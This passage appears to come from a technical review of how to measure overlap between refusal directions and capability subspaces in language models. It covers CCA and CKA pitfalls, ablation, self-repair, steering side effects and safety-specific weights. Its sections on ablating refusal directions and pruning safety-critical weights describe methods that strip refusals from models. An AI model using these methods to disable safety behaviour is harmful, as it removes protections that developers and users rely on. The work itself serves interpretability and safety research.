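With too few prompts, CCA gives perfect correlations whatever the data. Subtracting each column's average makes its n numbers add up to zero, so all the columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If p + q is greater than n − 1, the subspaces for X and Y must share a direction, which gives a correlation of 1. With three prompts, for instance, some combination of two arithmetic coordinates will almost always match a refusal coordinate exactly, even if all the numbers are random.

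*High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) calls the largest correlation useless in this situation. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) notes that every canonical correlation is 1 if even one group has at least as many variables as there are samples. Applying CCA to whole activations with 4,096 coordinates, using a few hundred prompts, would therefore produce a perfect correlation between refusal and anything else.

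Estimates of canonical correlations can be inaccurate even with enough prompts to avoid perfect correlations. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, simulated two groups of 20 variables with three nonzero canonical correlations (0.9, 0.7 and 0.5) and 17 that were zero. Even with 200 samples, ten times the number of variables in each group, the estimates for the 17 zeros were so high that nobody could tell by eye how many correlations were nonzero.

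Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe the Wachter distribution, which gives the canonical correlations to expect from large groups of unrelated variables. For two groups of p variables each, its upper end corresponds to a correlation of 2√(c(1 − c)), where c = p/n:

| Coordinates in each group | Prompts | Largest correlation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.60 |
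| 20 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.14 |

The formula is somewhat too high for groups of only a few coordinates, but it shows why a correlation of 0.6 can mean nothing.

The choice of prompts can also create a correlation. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful requests and half are arithmetic problems. The refusal component averages 1 on the requests and −1 on the problems, while the arithmetic component averages −1 and 1. Within each type of prompt, the two components vary independently with variance 1. Across all the prompts, each component has variance 2 and their covariance is −1, so the canonical correlation is 0.5. Within either type, it is zero. The 0.5 comes entirely from the difference in averages between harmful requests and arithmetic problems.

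Using only arithmetic problems would avoid this, but the refusal component may hardly vary across them. The amount of variation doesn't affect CCA, because whitening gives every direction a variance of 1. A refusal component with a standard deviation of 0.001 and one with a standard deviation of 10 could both have a correlation of 1 with arithmetic, although removing the variation in the smaller one would change almost nothing. CCA also subtracts the averages, so it can't detect the loss of a constant offset.

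### How to make the estimates more reliable

The simplest remedy for inflated correlations is to use fewer dimensions. Researchers often run principal component analysis (PCA) on each group first to find the directions of greatest variance, then run CCA on only those directions. Song and colleagues prove that keeping more components can only raise the estimated correlations. In one simulation with 30 samples, they mixed three correlated signals with two stronger, unrelated signals. Keeping five components gave roughly the right correlations, while keeping more gave overestimates and keeping fewer gave underestimates. The right number is harder to find in real data, because the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones the two groups share.

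Another remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a constant λ to each variance on the diagonals of Cxx and Cyy before whitening. With λ = 0.09, a direction with variance 1 keeps 96% of its whitened size, but one with variance 0.01 keeps only 32%. The penalty reduces the influence of directions that hardly vary, which partly corrects CCA's insensitivity to scale. But the result now depends on λ.

Researchers can choose λ by testing the fitted weights on held-out data. Huo and Dunbar (2025) did this in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, which compares what two speech-recognition designs represent about words, sounds and speakers. They averaged each score over nine fits (three samples of the data, with three splits each) and included an untrained network as a baseline. Any correlation that an untrained network produces comes from the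 input and the network's design, not from learning.

Held-out data are also the best protection against inflated correlations. The researcher finds a and b on one set of prompts and calculates the correlation between Xa and Yb on another. If the groups are unrelated, the held-out correlation will be close to zero on average, however high the correlation was on the original prompts.

A shuffled baseline gives a similar check. The researcher pairs each row of X with a random row of Y, repeats the analysis many times, and sees how often the shuffled data give a correlation as high as the real data do. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this kind, fitting the same subspace methods to random labels. In the example with harmful requests and arithmetic problems, the researcher would have to shuffle rows only within each type of prompt.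 Shuffling all the rows together would break the pairing by type, so the misleading correlation of 0.5 would look real.

### SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adapted CCA to compare whole layers of neural networks. The method first uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the directions that account for 99% of a layer's variation, then applies CCA to those directions and averages the correlations.

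CCA alone isn't enough to measure overlap. Suppose representation A has 50 dimensions, while B and C each have 200. Both B and C contain all of A, but the other 150 dimensions of B are noise, while those of C carry useful information. Comparing A with B gives the same canonical correlations as comparing A with C. CCA therefore doesn't show that A contains nearly everything important in B but only part of what is important in C. Discarding low-variance directions before applying CCA can help if the noise is small.

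Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the shared directions mattered for the network's accuracy. They compared two image classifiers trained from different random starts and projected a 512-dimensional layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions. The classifier remained nearly as accurate as it was with the whole layer. The experiment is the reverse of ablation, since it keeps the chosen directions and removes everything else.

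SVCCA still weights every remaining direction equally when averaging the correlations. Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's output. If one direction has a correlation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8, and another has a correlation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2, PWCCA gives 0.74, while the plain average is 0.5. In their simulations, adding noise dimensions lowered the plain average sharply but had much less effect on PWCCA. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the result.

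Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, criticised CCA for giving the same result after any invertible linear transformation, such as stretching one coordinate a thousandfold. They proved that every measure with this property gives the same score to any layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples. They also argued that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, and networks tend to learn along those directions first.

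They tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starts. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. The measures identified it this often:

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
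| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, is the alternative that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. It compares similarities between prompts instead of looking for the best-matching directions. The researcher takes the dot product of every pair of rows in X, does the same in Y, and measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. In its linear form, this simplifies to

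CKA = |Y'X|² / (|X'X| |Y'Y|)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and directions with more variance count for more.

Suppose a refusal coordinate has a variance of 1 and there are two arithmetic coordinates. The first is always a tenth of the refusal coordinate, and the second has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to it. The canonical correlation is 1 because the first arithmetic coordinate is an exact multiple of the refusal coordinate, but CKA is only about 0.01. If the first arithmetic coordinate instead equals the refusal coordinate and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, the canonical correlation is still 1, but CKA rises to nearly 1.

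The poor results for CCA may not apply to language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated their test on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well and mean squared CCA was among the best, but CCA missed differences in scale between two kinds of transformer layer. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* that the choice of measure can affect conclusions about whether a model represents different languages in the same way. CKA is still used, for example in *RL's Razor* (2025), which also describes a version restricted to inputs that are close neighbours in both representations.

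CKA solves only the problem of scale in predicting the damage from ablation. In the example with two coordinates that are always equal, CKA and the canonical correlation are both 1, but removing one coordinate leaves the other intact. CKA also subtracts the averages, so it does not detect a constant offset.

### Confidence and accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used CCA to compare two subspaces within a language model. They wanted to find out why models state high confidence in answers that are often wrong. When a well-calibrated model says it is 80% confident, it should be right 80% of the time.

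Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations could predict both the model's accuracy on each question, measured over 50 attempts, and the confidence it stated separately, without solving the problem. On test questions, the probes reached an R² (the share of the variation that a probe accounts for) of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

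Two probes can be orthogonal even if accuracy and confidence share other directions, so Miao and Ungar also compared subspaces. They used PCA to reduce the activations to 200 dimensions, which kept more than 96% of the variance. To find ten directions for accuracy, they fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another to what remained, and so on. They did the same for confidence. They measured principal angles between these ten-dimensional subspaces, but applied CCA only to the top five directions of each. They also removed each subspace in turn and tested how well a probe could still predict the other quantity:

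| Measure | Result across layers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean principal angle | 76.0° to 79.6° | 79.1° ± 0.8° for random subspaces |
| Smallest principal angle | 56.8° at one early layer, over 62° at later layers | None given |
| Largest canonical correlation | 0.40 at one layer, 0.23 to 0.36 at most others | None given |
| Confidence R² kept after removing the accuracy subspace | 96% to 99% | About 0% after removing its own subspace |
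| Accuracy R² kept after removing the confidence subspace | 72% to 96% | About 0% after removing its own subspace |

The mean angles are close to chance. Random subspaces here are about 79° apart because PCA had reduced the space to 200 dimensions. In the full activation space, they would be closer to 90° apart. The formula for chance correlations also applies to random subspaces, with the 200 dimensions in place of the number of prompts. It gives a largest cosine of about 0.44, or a smallest angle of 64°. An angle of 62° is therefore unremarkable, but 56.8° suggests slightly more overlap than chance at that layer.

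The canonical correlations are harder to judge because Miao and Ungar did not report a shuffled baseline. They calculated the correlations on test questions, which the probes hadn't seen, but if they also chose the weights a and b on those questions, the correlations are too high. With five coordinates in each group, the formula gives a chance correlation of about 0.44 for 100 test cases and 0.14 for 1,000. This error would make unrelated subspaces look related, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion that accuracy and confidence have little in common. Even a true correlation of 0.40 would mean the best-matched pair of combinations shared only 16% of their variance.

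The removal test shows asymmetric overlap. Removing the accuracy subspace hardly affected predictions of confidence, but removing the confidence subspace reduced the R² for accuracy by up to 28%. Accuracy was harder to predict even before removal, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage of its R². Still, a mean angle close to chance doesn't guarantee that removal will be harmless. The test also measured only what a probe could recover, not whether the model still solved the problems.

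The measured overlap depended heavily on the prompts. Miao and Ungar estimated a confidence direction and an accuracy direction by difference of means. The cosine between them reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. In that second setting, steering the model's confidence also made its answers less accurate. A researcher who used only separate prompts would have missed this.

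### A test for refusal and general ability

No published study appears to have applied CCA to refusal and a general ability. Maskey and colleagues compared kinds of refusal using cosines and explained variance. Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred from lower benchmark scores that refusal is entangled with general abilities.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) includes part of the necessary removal test. Ablating the refusal direction stopped refusals on a set of harmful requests in two models and roughly halved them in a third. In all three, a probe for moral content was 100% accurate before and after ablation. This suggests that the models still represented moral content, but the probe's accuracy could stay at 100% despite a partial loss. A graded measure such as R² would be more sensitive.

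A study of refusal and arithmetic could combine Miao and Ungar's design with the missing baselines:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for estimating the subspaces, one for choosing the CCA weights, and one for measuring the correlations.
2. Estimate a refusal subspace of about five dimensions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to reduce contamination from harmful topics, which is to pair each harmless question with a refusal and a willing answer and compare the activations.
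3. Estimate an arithmetic subspace of the same size, using probes for quantities that the model needs, such as intermediate results.
4. Record both sets of coordinates on at least 1,000 arithmetic problems, along with the average and variance of the refusal component.
5. Calculate the held-out canonical correlations with a ridge penalty, and compare them with shuffles among problems of similar difficulty and format.
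6. Measure the principal angles, then remove each subspace in turn and test both the probes and the model's answers. Remove other subspaces of the same size as controls, including some with as much variance as the refusal subspace.

The coordinates are recorded on arithmetic problems because any loss of arithmetic ability would occur there. If the prompts mixed arithmetic problems with harmful requests, the correlations would mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The average in step 4 would show whether ablation also removes a large constant offset, which neither the angles nor the correlations can detect.

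If the angles were near chance but the correlations were well above the shuffled baseline, refusal and arithmetic would vary together without sharing directions. Removing one should then leave most of the other intact. Small angles with low correlations would be more worrying, because ablation could add noise to the arithmetic readings, as in the example with a covariance of −0.75. If both measures were near chance but the model still got worse at arithmetic, researchers would have to look for other causes, such as the constant offset, normalisation, or errors that build up over repeated removals.

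## Whether measured overlap predicts damage

Researchers measure overlap largely to predict which abilities an ablation will harm. The prediction depends on four premises:

1. The removed direction overlaps the capability subspace.
2. Activations on the task have a component along that direction.
3. Later layers use that component.
4. Nothing later in the model compensates for its loss.

If all four are true, the ability should get worse. An overlap score is evidence only for the first, so a high score doesn't imply damage if any of the others is false. Ablation might also harm an ability whose directions don't overlap with the ablated one, so a low score doesn't rule out damage.

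### The overlap and the component

The overlap score measures lost squared length, and *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that effects on meaning need separate evaluation.

The score can also be unreliable. Sharma and colleagues estimated two-dimensional subspaces for five kinds of refusal, then re-estimated them from random resamples of the same prompts. In Llama-3-8B, estimates of the same subspace had an average overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.54 between subspaces for different kinds of refusal at the same layer. The corresponding averages were 0.40 and 0.31 in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.33 and 0.31 in Mistral-7B. All of these are hundreds of times higher than chance. But in Mistral, two estimates of the same subspace were barely more alike than subspaces for different kinds of refusal, so many of the differences in overlap between pairs could be noise.

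Measuring whether a task's activations have a component along the removed direction is easy, but the component's average size isn't enough to predict the effect of removing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes ablations on a scale based on pairs of statements that are alike except that one is true and the other false. On this scale, 1 is a statement's normal value, −1 is its counterpart's value, and 0 is halfway between.

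Suppose that the component along some direction is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, and that a higher value makes the model more likely to judge a statement true. Setting the component to zero puts both statements below the false one's normal value, so the model becomes more likely to judge either one false. It would then do worse on true statements and better on false ones, and its total score on a test with both might hardly change.

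### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find information in activations that the model never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports this in small networks that process sequences of brackets. A probe could read distances from a subspace of the activations, but removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of that subspace had no effect on the networks' answers, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused substantial losses. If researchers used such a probe to estimate a capability subspace, a high overlap with refusal would wrongly predict damage.

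Such cases may be exceptions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes an experiment on other small networks in which probe directions were removed one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Removing all of these directions from the running network caused a relative loss of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.039. But removing one subspace, which carried parity (whether a count is odd or even), caused no loss, even though it took 23 directions to erase.

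The same experiment shows why removing a single direction can be misleading. The information often remained readable from other directions, so an ability could survive the ablation even though the network had been using the removed direction. Unlike angles, canonical correlation can detect this redundancy.

### How later layers compensate

Removing one part of a model can leave its output nearly unchanged, because later parts adjust their contributions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate.

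*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures this compensation for single attention heads. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts overcorrected, and the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

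Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later parts of a model counteract an earlier part all the time, rather than switching on as backups when it fails. Ablating the earlier part therefore leaves them with nothing to counteract. Suppose an early neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer and a later one responds by subtracting 4. Ablating the early neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. An experimenter who expected a drop of 10 would think that the model had made up the other 4, although nothing new had switched on.

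The researchers tested this idea in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these neurons to several values and measured how 81 later units responded. In 68 of them, the unit's contribution changed reliably with the strength of the signal, and straight lines fitted to three values predicted the responses at values in between fairly well. Of these, 52 opposed the signal. The other 16 passed it on, which would make a loss worse. The researchers chose units connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

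If they are right, the compensation is proportional to the loss and already present in the intact model, so it might be predictable from the weights. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction that the early neurons write to tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). However, this alignment predicted a unit's ordinary contribution about equally well, and it didn't predict whether the unit would oppose the signal or pass it on. Still, like the formula for the loss, it accounts for what later parts of the model read, which an overlap score leaves out.

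Later layers also dampen small disturbances, though not equally in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed activations near the start of six models and measured the effect near the end. Some disturbances followed a single difference-of-means direction, such as one for gender, and others a mixture of two. The mixtures had slightly less effect. For two equally sensitive directions, the fitted curves imply that an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect as either direction alone. Mixing random directions did not reduce the effect in this way. Refusal directions usually come from the same kind of estimate as the single directions, so later layers may correct their removal a little less well than they correct a random disturbance.

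The effect also depends on the kind of disturbance. In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, changes in an activation's length grew only about a third as much by the last layer as equally large changes in its direction. *Detecting the Disturbance* describes recovery along the disturbed direction, but when researchers ablate that direction at every layer, the model can compensate only in other directions.

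A model can also recover by correcting itself in the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B away from the question it was answering. In 3.8% of cases, the model started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering continued. Long chains of thought give a model more chances to correct itself, but the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated still lost accuracy.

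### Orthogonal directions that interact

Low overlap doesn't guarantee that ablation will leave other abilities undamaged, because a layer can read from one direction and write to another. Suppose u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), and a layer adds half of the component along u to the component along v. The layer turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 2). If an experimenter ablates u first, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer adds nothing. The component along v is then 1 instead of 2, even though the cosine between u and v is zero.

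Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this kind of interaction between two refusal directions. One was the usual difference of means, and they found the other by gradient descent, constraining it to be orthogonal to the first. They ablated each in turn and measured the cosine between the other direction and the activations on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction lowered the cosine with the other in later layers. Ablation also shortens the activations, but that alone would raise the cosine, so it can't explain the drop.

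They therefore define a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer studied. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several refusal directions that barely affected each other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together reduced refusals further, which suggests that they act through at least partly separate mechanisms.

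All of these directions control refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal is independent of arithmetic. Researchers also have to run the model with one direction ablated to measure representational independence, since they can't calculate it from the directions alone. But the same method could work for arithmetic. Researchers could ablate the refusal direction while the model solves problems and check whether the directions for intermediate results are as strong as before. A decline would show an indirect effect that measuring the angle at one layer would miss.

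### Overlap between kinds of refusal

Sharma and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts how much removing one kind of refusal affects another. They studied six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful content, copyright, sexual content, deception, and other policy breaches. For each request, they compared the model's activations when it was instructed to comply and when it was instructed to follow safety policies strictly. They used the main directions of these differences to define a two-dimensional subspace for each category.

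A model's tendency to refuse was measured as the log-probability of answering "REFUSE" minus that of answering "COMPLY". A fall of 4 in this margin divides the odds of refusing by about 55.

They measured overlap without the two directions most correlated with this margin, because the shared choice between refusing and complying makes all five subspaces look alike. Then they projected out one category's raw subspace and measured the change in the margin on requests from every category. These are the averages over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models:

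| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing a category's two-dimensional subspace had 147 to 319 times the effect of removing a random one on that same category, and about 140 to 290 times the effect on other categories. The effect clearly depends on which two dimensions are removed. But the comparison doesn't show that overlap is the cause, because a random subspace contains very little of the variation in activations. Overlap was twice as high in Llama as in Mistral, yet in all three models the effect on other categories was more than 90% of the effect on the same category.

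Within each model, overlap was only weakly related to the size of the effect. Across pairs of categories and layers, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. In the smaller models, the correlation was 0.43 for Llama, 0.16 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in effects, and a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4%.

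Even these correlations depend on how many decision-related directions the researchers removed before measuring overlap. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.54 with one direction removed, 0.43 with two, 0.32 with three and 0.02 with four. The researchers chose two for the main results, partly because it gave a strong correlation. The measurements also come from neighbouring layers of the same models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent measurements would be.

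Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why removing one subspace has a larger effect than removing the other. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the policy subspace lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, but removing the harmful-content subspace lowered the margin on policy requests by only 0.21. The researchers found similar asymmetries in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In Gemma, the mathematics and science subspaces had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the mathematics subspace lowered the sycophancy margin on science questions by 3.15, while removing the science subspace raised the margin on mathematics questions by 0.25.

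### Closeness to the decision

The effect depended far more on which subspace the researchers removed than on which category they tested. The table gives the range of effects across all five categories at the eighth layer from the output. It also gives the smallest angle between each removed subspace and the decision subspace, which consists of the two directions most correlated with the margin:

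| Removed subspace | Gemma-2-9B, angle | Gemma-2-9B, effects | Mistral-7B, angle | Mistral-7B, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37.2° | +2.85 to +3.84 | 71.6° | −1.47 to −1.61 |
| Other policy breaches | 49.0° | −6.71 to −8.73 | 64.5° | −14.72 to −16.20 |
| Harmful content | 57.2° | −0.21 to −0.47 | 72.8° | −0.11 to −0.35 |
| Deception | 75.2° | −6.99 to −7.86 | 34.9° | −0.31 to −0.58 |
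| Sexual content | 79.7° | +0.31 to +1.31 | 56.4° | −16.20 to −17.65 |

The near-uniform rows make sense if each removal mainly shifts the general choice between refusing and complying. Such a shift would affect all five categories regardless of how much their subspaces overlap.

Sharma and colleagues propose that overlap lets one category affect another, and that closeness to the decision subspace determines how strong the effect is. When they grouped pairs by angle, overlap predicted the effect better for subspaces close to the decision subspace in Gemma and Llama. This pattern was much less clear in Mistral.

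The table gives this idea little support. In Mistral, the deception subspace was closest to the decision subspace but had some of the smallest effects. In Gemma, it was among the furthest and had some of the largest effects. The paper's results for the larger models are also inconsistent, since one analysis links larger angles to stronger effects in several models. Closeness to the decision probably matters, but these angles don't measure it reliably. The decision subspace consists of directions that correlate with the margin, and these may not cause the model's choice.

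The researchers also split pairs of subspaces into shared and private parts. If overlap carried the effects from one category to another, removing the shared part should affect both categories, while removing a private part should mostly affect one. In Llama-3-8B, removing the shared part of the deception and sexual-content subspaces changed the margins by about 0.9, but removing the part private to sexual content changed both by more than 2.6.

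All of these effects are on whether the model refuses a request or agrees with the user, not on general benchmarks. A subspace close to the decision to refuse may not affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. To predict a loss in arithmetic, researchers would need to measure how close the subspace is to the directions that determine the model's numerical answer.

### Evidence from steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared the angles between behaviours' directions with the effects of steering along them. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to be shut down, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each model along one behaviour's direction at a time and measured the effect on each of the other six. Repeating this at seven depths in each model, always at the same relative strength, gave 1,176 measurements.

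The cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with how steering one behaviour affected the other, which is very unlikely to be chance. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore helped to predict whether steering one behaviour would increase or decrease the other, but not by how much.

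The result for sizes is more relevant to ablation than the result for signs. Ablating a direction r has the same effect as ablating −r, but their cosines with any third direction have opposite signs. The sign of a cosine therefore can't predict the effect of an ablation unless researchers also know the sign of the activation's component along r. Steering adds the same amount to every activation, so these experiments don't test the premise that the task's activations have a component along r for ablation to remove.

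Raj also measured losses in general abilities but did not compare them with overlap. For each behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) within a set limit. When Raj tested the chosen settings on new questions, only 9 of 24 still changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did.

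Abilities outside the three protected tests could still suffer. Under the three-point limit, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and 14 of the 56 individual changes were clear losses, so the average is more trustworthy than any single result. Stronger steering tended to do more harm. Its strength had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the drop in GSM8K score and 0.82 with the increase in prediction loss on ordinary text. The size of a disturbance may therefore help predict damage even when its angle doesn't.

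Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models, using another language model to score the answers. Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested. No measure of similarity between directions explained more than 23% of the variation in these effects.

When steering either of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two behaviours' directions is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects. Cosine with the refusal direction also failed to predict which kinds of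 steering would affect refusal.

Ong and colleagues had more success when they took later layers into account. They ran the models without steering and learned how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later. From this they estimated what a steering direction would become at the later layer, then compared the result with a probe for each behaviour. This correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged. The size of the change depended mainly on the behaviour, since some are easier to disturb than others. If the same is true of abilities, many different ablations could damage a model's arithmetic, whether or not it overlaps much with refusal.

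A correlation between overlap and damage wouldn't prove that overlap causes the damage. To test that, researchers could compare directions that overlap the arithmetic subspace to different degrees, but whose ablation reduces refusals equally and removes equally large components from the model's activations on arithmetic problems. *GCPO* (2026) reports a similar experiment on changes to a model's weights during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Increasing the part of an update that lay in a principal subspace (the span of a few leading directions) progressively lowered accuracy, while the update's total size stayed the same. Updates within that subspace did much more harm than matched updates in a random one. Overlap can therefore cause damage when training changes the weights, but the experiment didn't test whether it does so when researchers remove a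 direction from activations.

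## Whether safety occupies a subspace of its own

A model learns to refuse when training changes its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies activations. If those changes lay along a few directions that other tasks hardly used, researchers could in principle remove or protect refusal without affecting arithmetic. These directions would form a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues set two conditions for such a subspace. It should contain most of any weight change that makes the model more or less safe, and so little of any change made for an unrelated task that the model stays as safe as before.

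### Ranked directions in a weight update

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into an output Wx. When training replaces W with W + Δ, the difference Δ is the weight update, and the output changes by Δx. Singular value decomposition writes the update as a sum of simple parts:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁' + s₂u₂v₂' + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each s is a strength. The first part takes the input's component along v₁, multiplies it by s₁ and writes the result along u₁. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, and *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls them the ranks of the update.

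For example, the update with rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6) is the sum of two rank-one components, with strengths 10 and 1. The first reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0.6, 0.8). The second reads along (0, 1) and writes along (0.8, −0.6). The squared entries of the matrix add up to 101, which is 10² + 1², so the first component accounts for 99% of the update's squared size. If the first component changes the style of every answer and the second produces refusals, keeping only the first would lose all the refusals.

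Researchers can also compare one update with the leading directions of another. They can project the first update onto those directions, which keeps only the part that lies along them, or remove that part and keep the rest.

### A small part that looks separate

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence for a separate safety component in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for parts of two Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. They scored individual weights, which they call neurons, and also split each weight matrix into ranks according to its outputs on the two kinds of text. About 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, mattered only for safety. Without them, the models lost most of their tendency to refuse. The smaller model's average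 accuracy on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

Wei and colleagues got this result only by excluding the components that were also important for ordinary instructions. Without that exclusion, removing the weights with the highest safety scores cut average accuracy to about 35%, and removing only the top safety rank out of 4,096 cut it to 38%. Guessing would average 37.5%, since three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so the model had lost essentially all of the ability these tests measure. Wei and colleagues point out that a model can't properly refuse a request for steps to commit fraud unless it understands that the request is for steps and that fraud is illegal.

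Against the same baseline, the damage from the more careful removal looks less mild. A fall in the average score from 58% to 50% would erase about two-fifths of the margin above guessing, although at least one choice of ranks left the average at 58%. In all six tests the model also chooses between given answers, so the scores could easily fail to reflect damage to multi-step arithmetic.

Part of the finding follows from the exclusion. Researchers set aside everything that scored highly on ordinary instructions, so what remained was unlikely to matter much for performance on them. The remainder's strong effect on refusals is more informative, because the exclusion didn't guarantee it.

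Another experiment counts against the first condition for a safety subspace. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. Even with about two-thirds of the weights frozen, refusals weakened almost as much as without freezing, except when the fine-tuning was very brief. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the original mechanism, which would let it damage safety without changing the weights that normally support it.

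Perin and colleagues studied a training update rather than the finished weights. They trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then rebuilt the model using only the strongest ranks of the update. With six ranks per matrix, the share of harmful requests it answered was within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. They then strengthened those six ranks and fine-tuned the model on GSM8K. It answered none of the harmful test requests and scored 36.5% in mathematics, compared with 11% and 37.1% without the strengthening.

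So a few directions can be enough to make a model safer, and strengthening them need not interfere with learning mathematics. But the experiment doesn't show that these directions affect only safety, because the preference data also rewarded helpfulness and the same six ranks may have improved ordinary answers too.

### Whether different data identify the same region

If a safety region is a real part of the model, researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by using each method on ten datasets to find ten regions. They then divided the number of components shared by all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. The result is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no component appears in all ten.

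With the two scores that Wei and colleagues used for individual weights, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 for one and from 0.55 to 0.72 for the other, depending on the model and the size of the region. After Li and colleagues excluded the weights important for ordinary instructions, the ranges fell to 0.15 to 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.37, respectively. The weights that seemed specific to safety therefore depended most on the choice of data.

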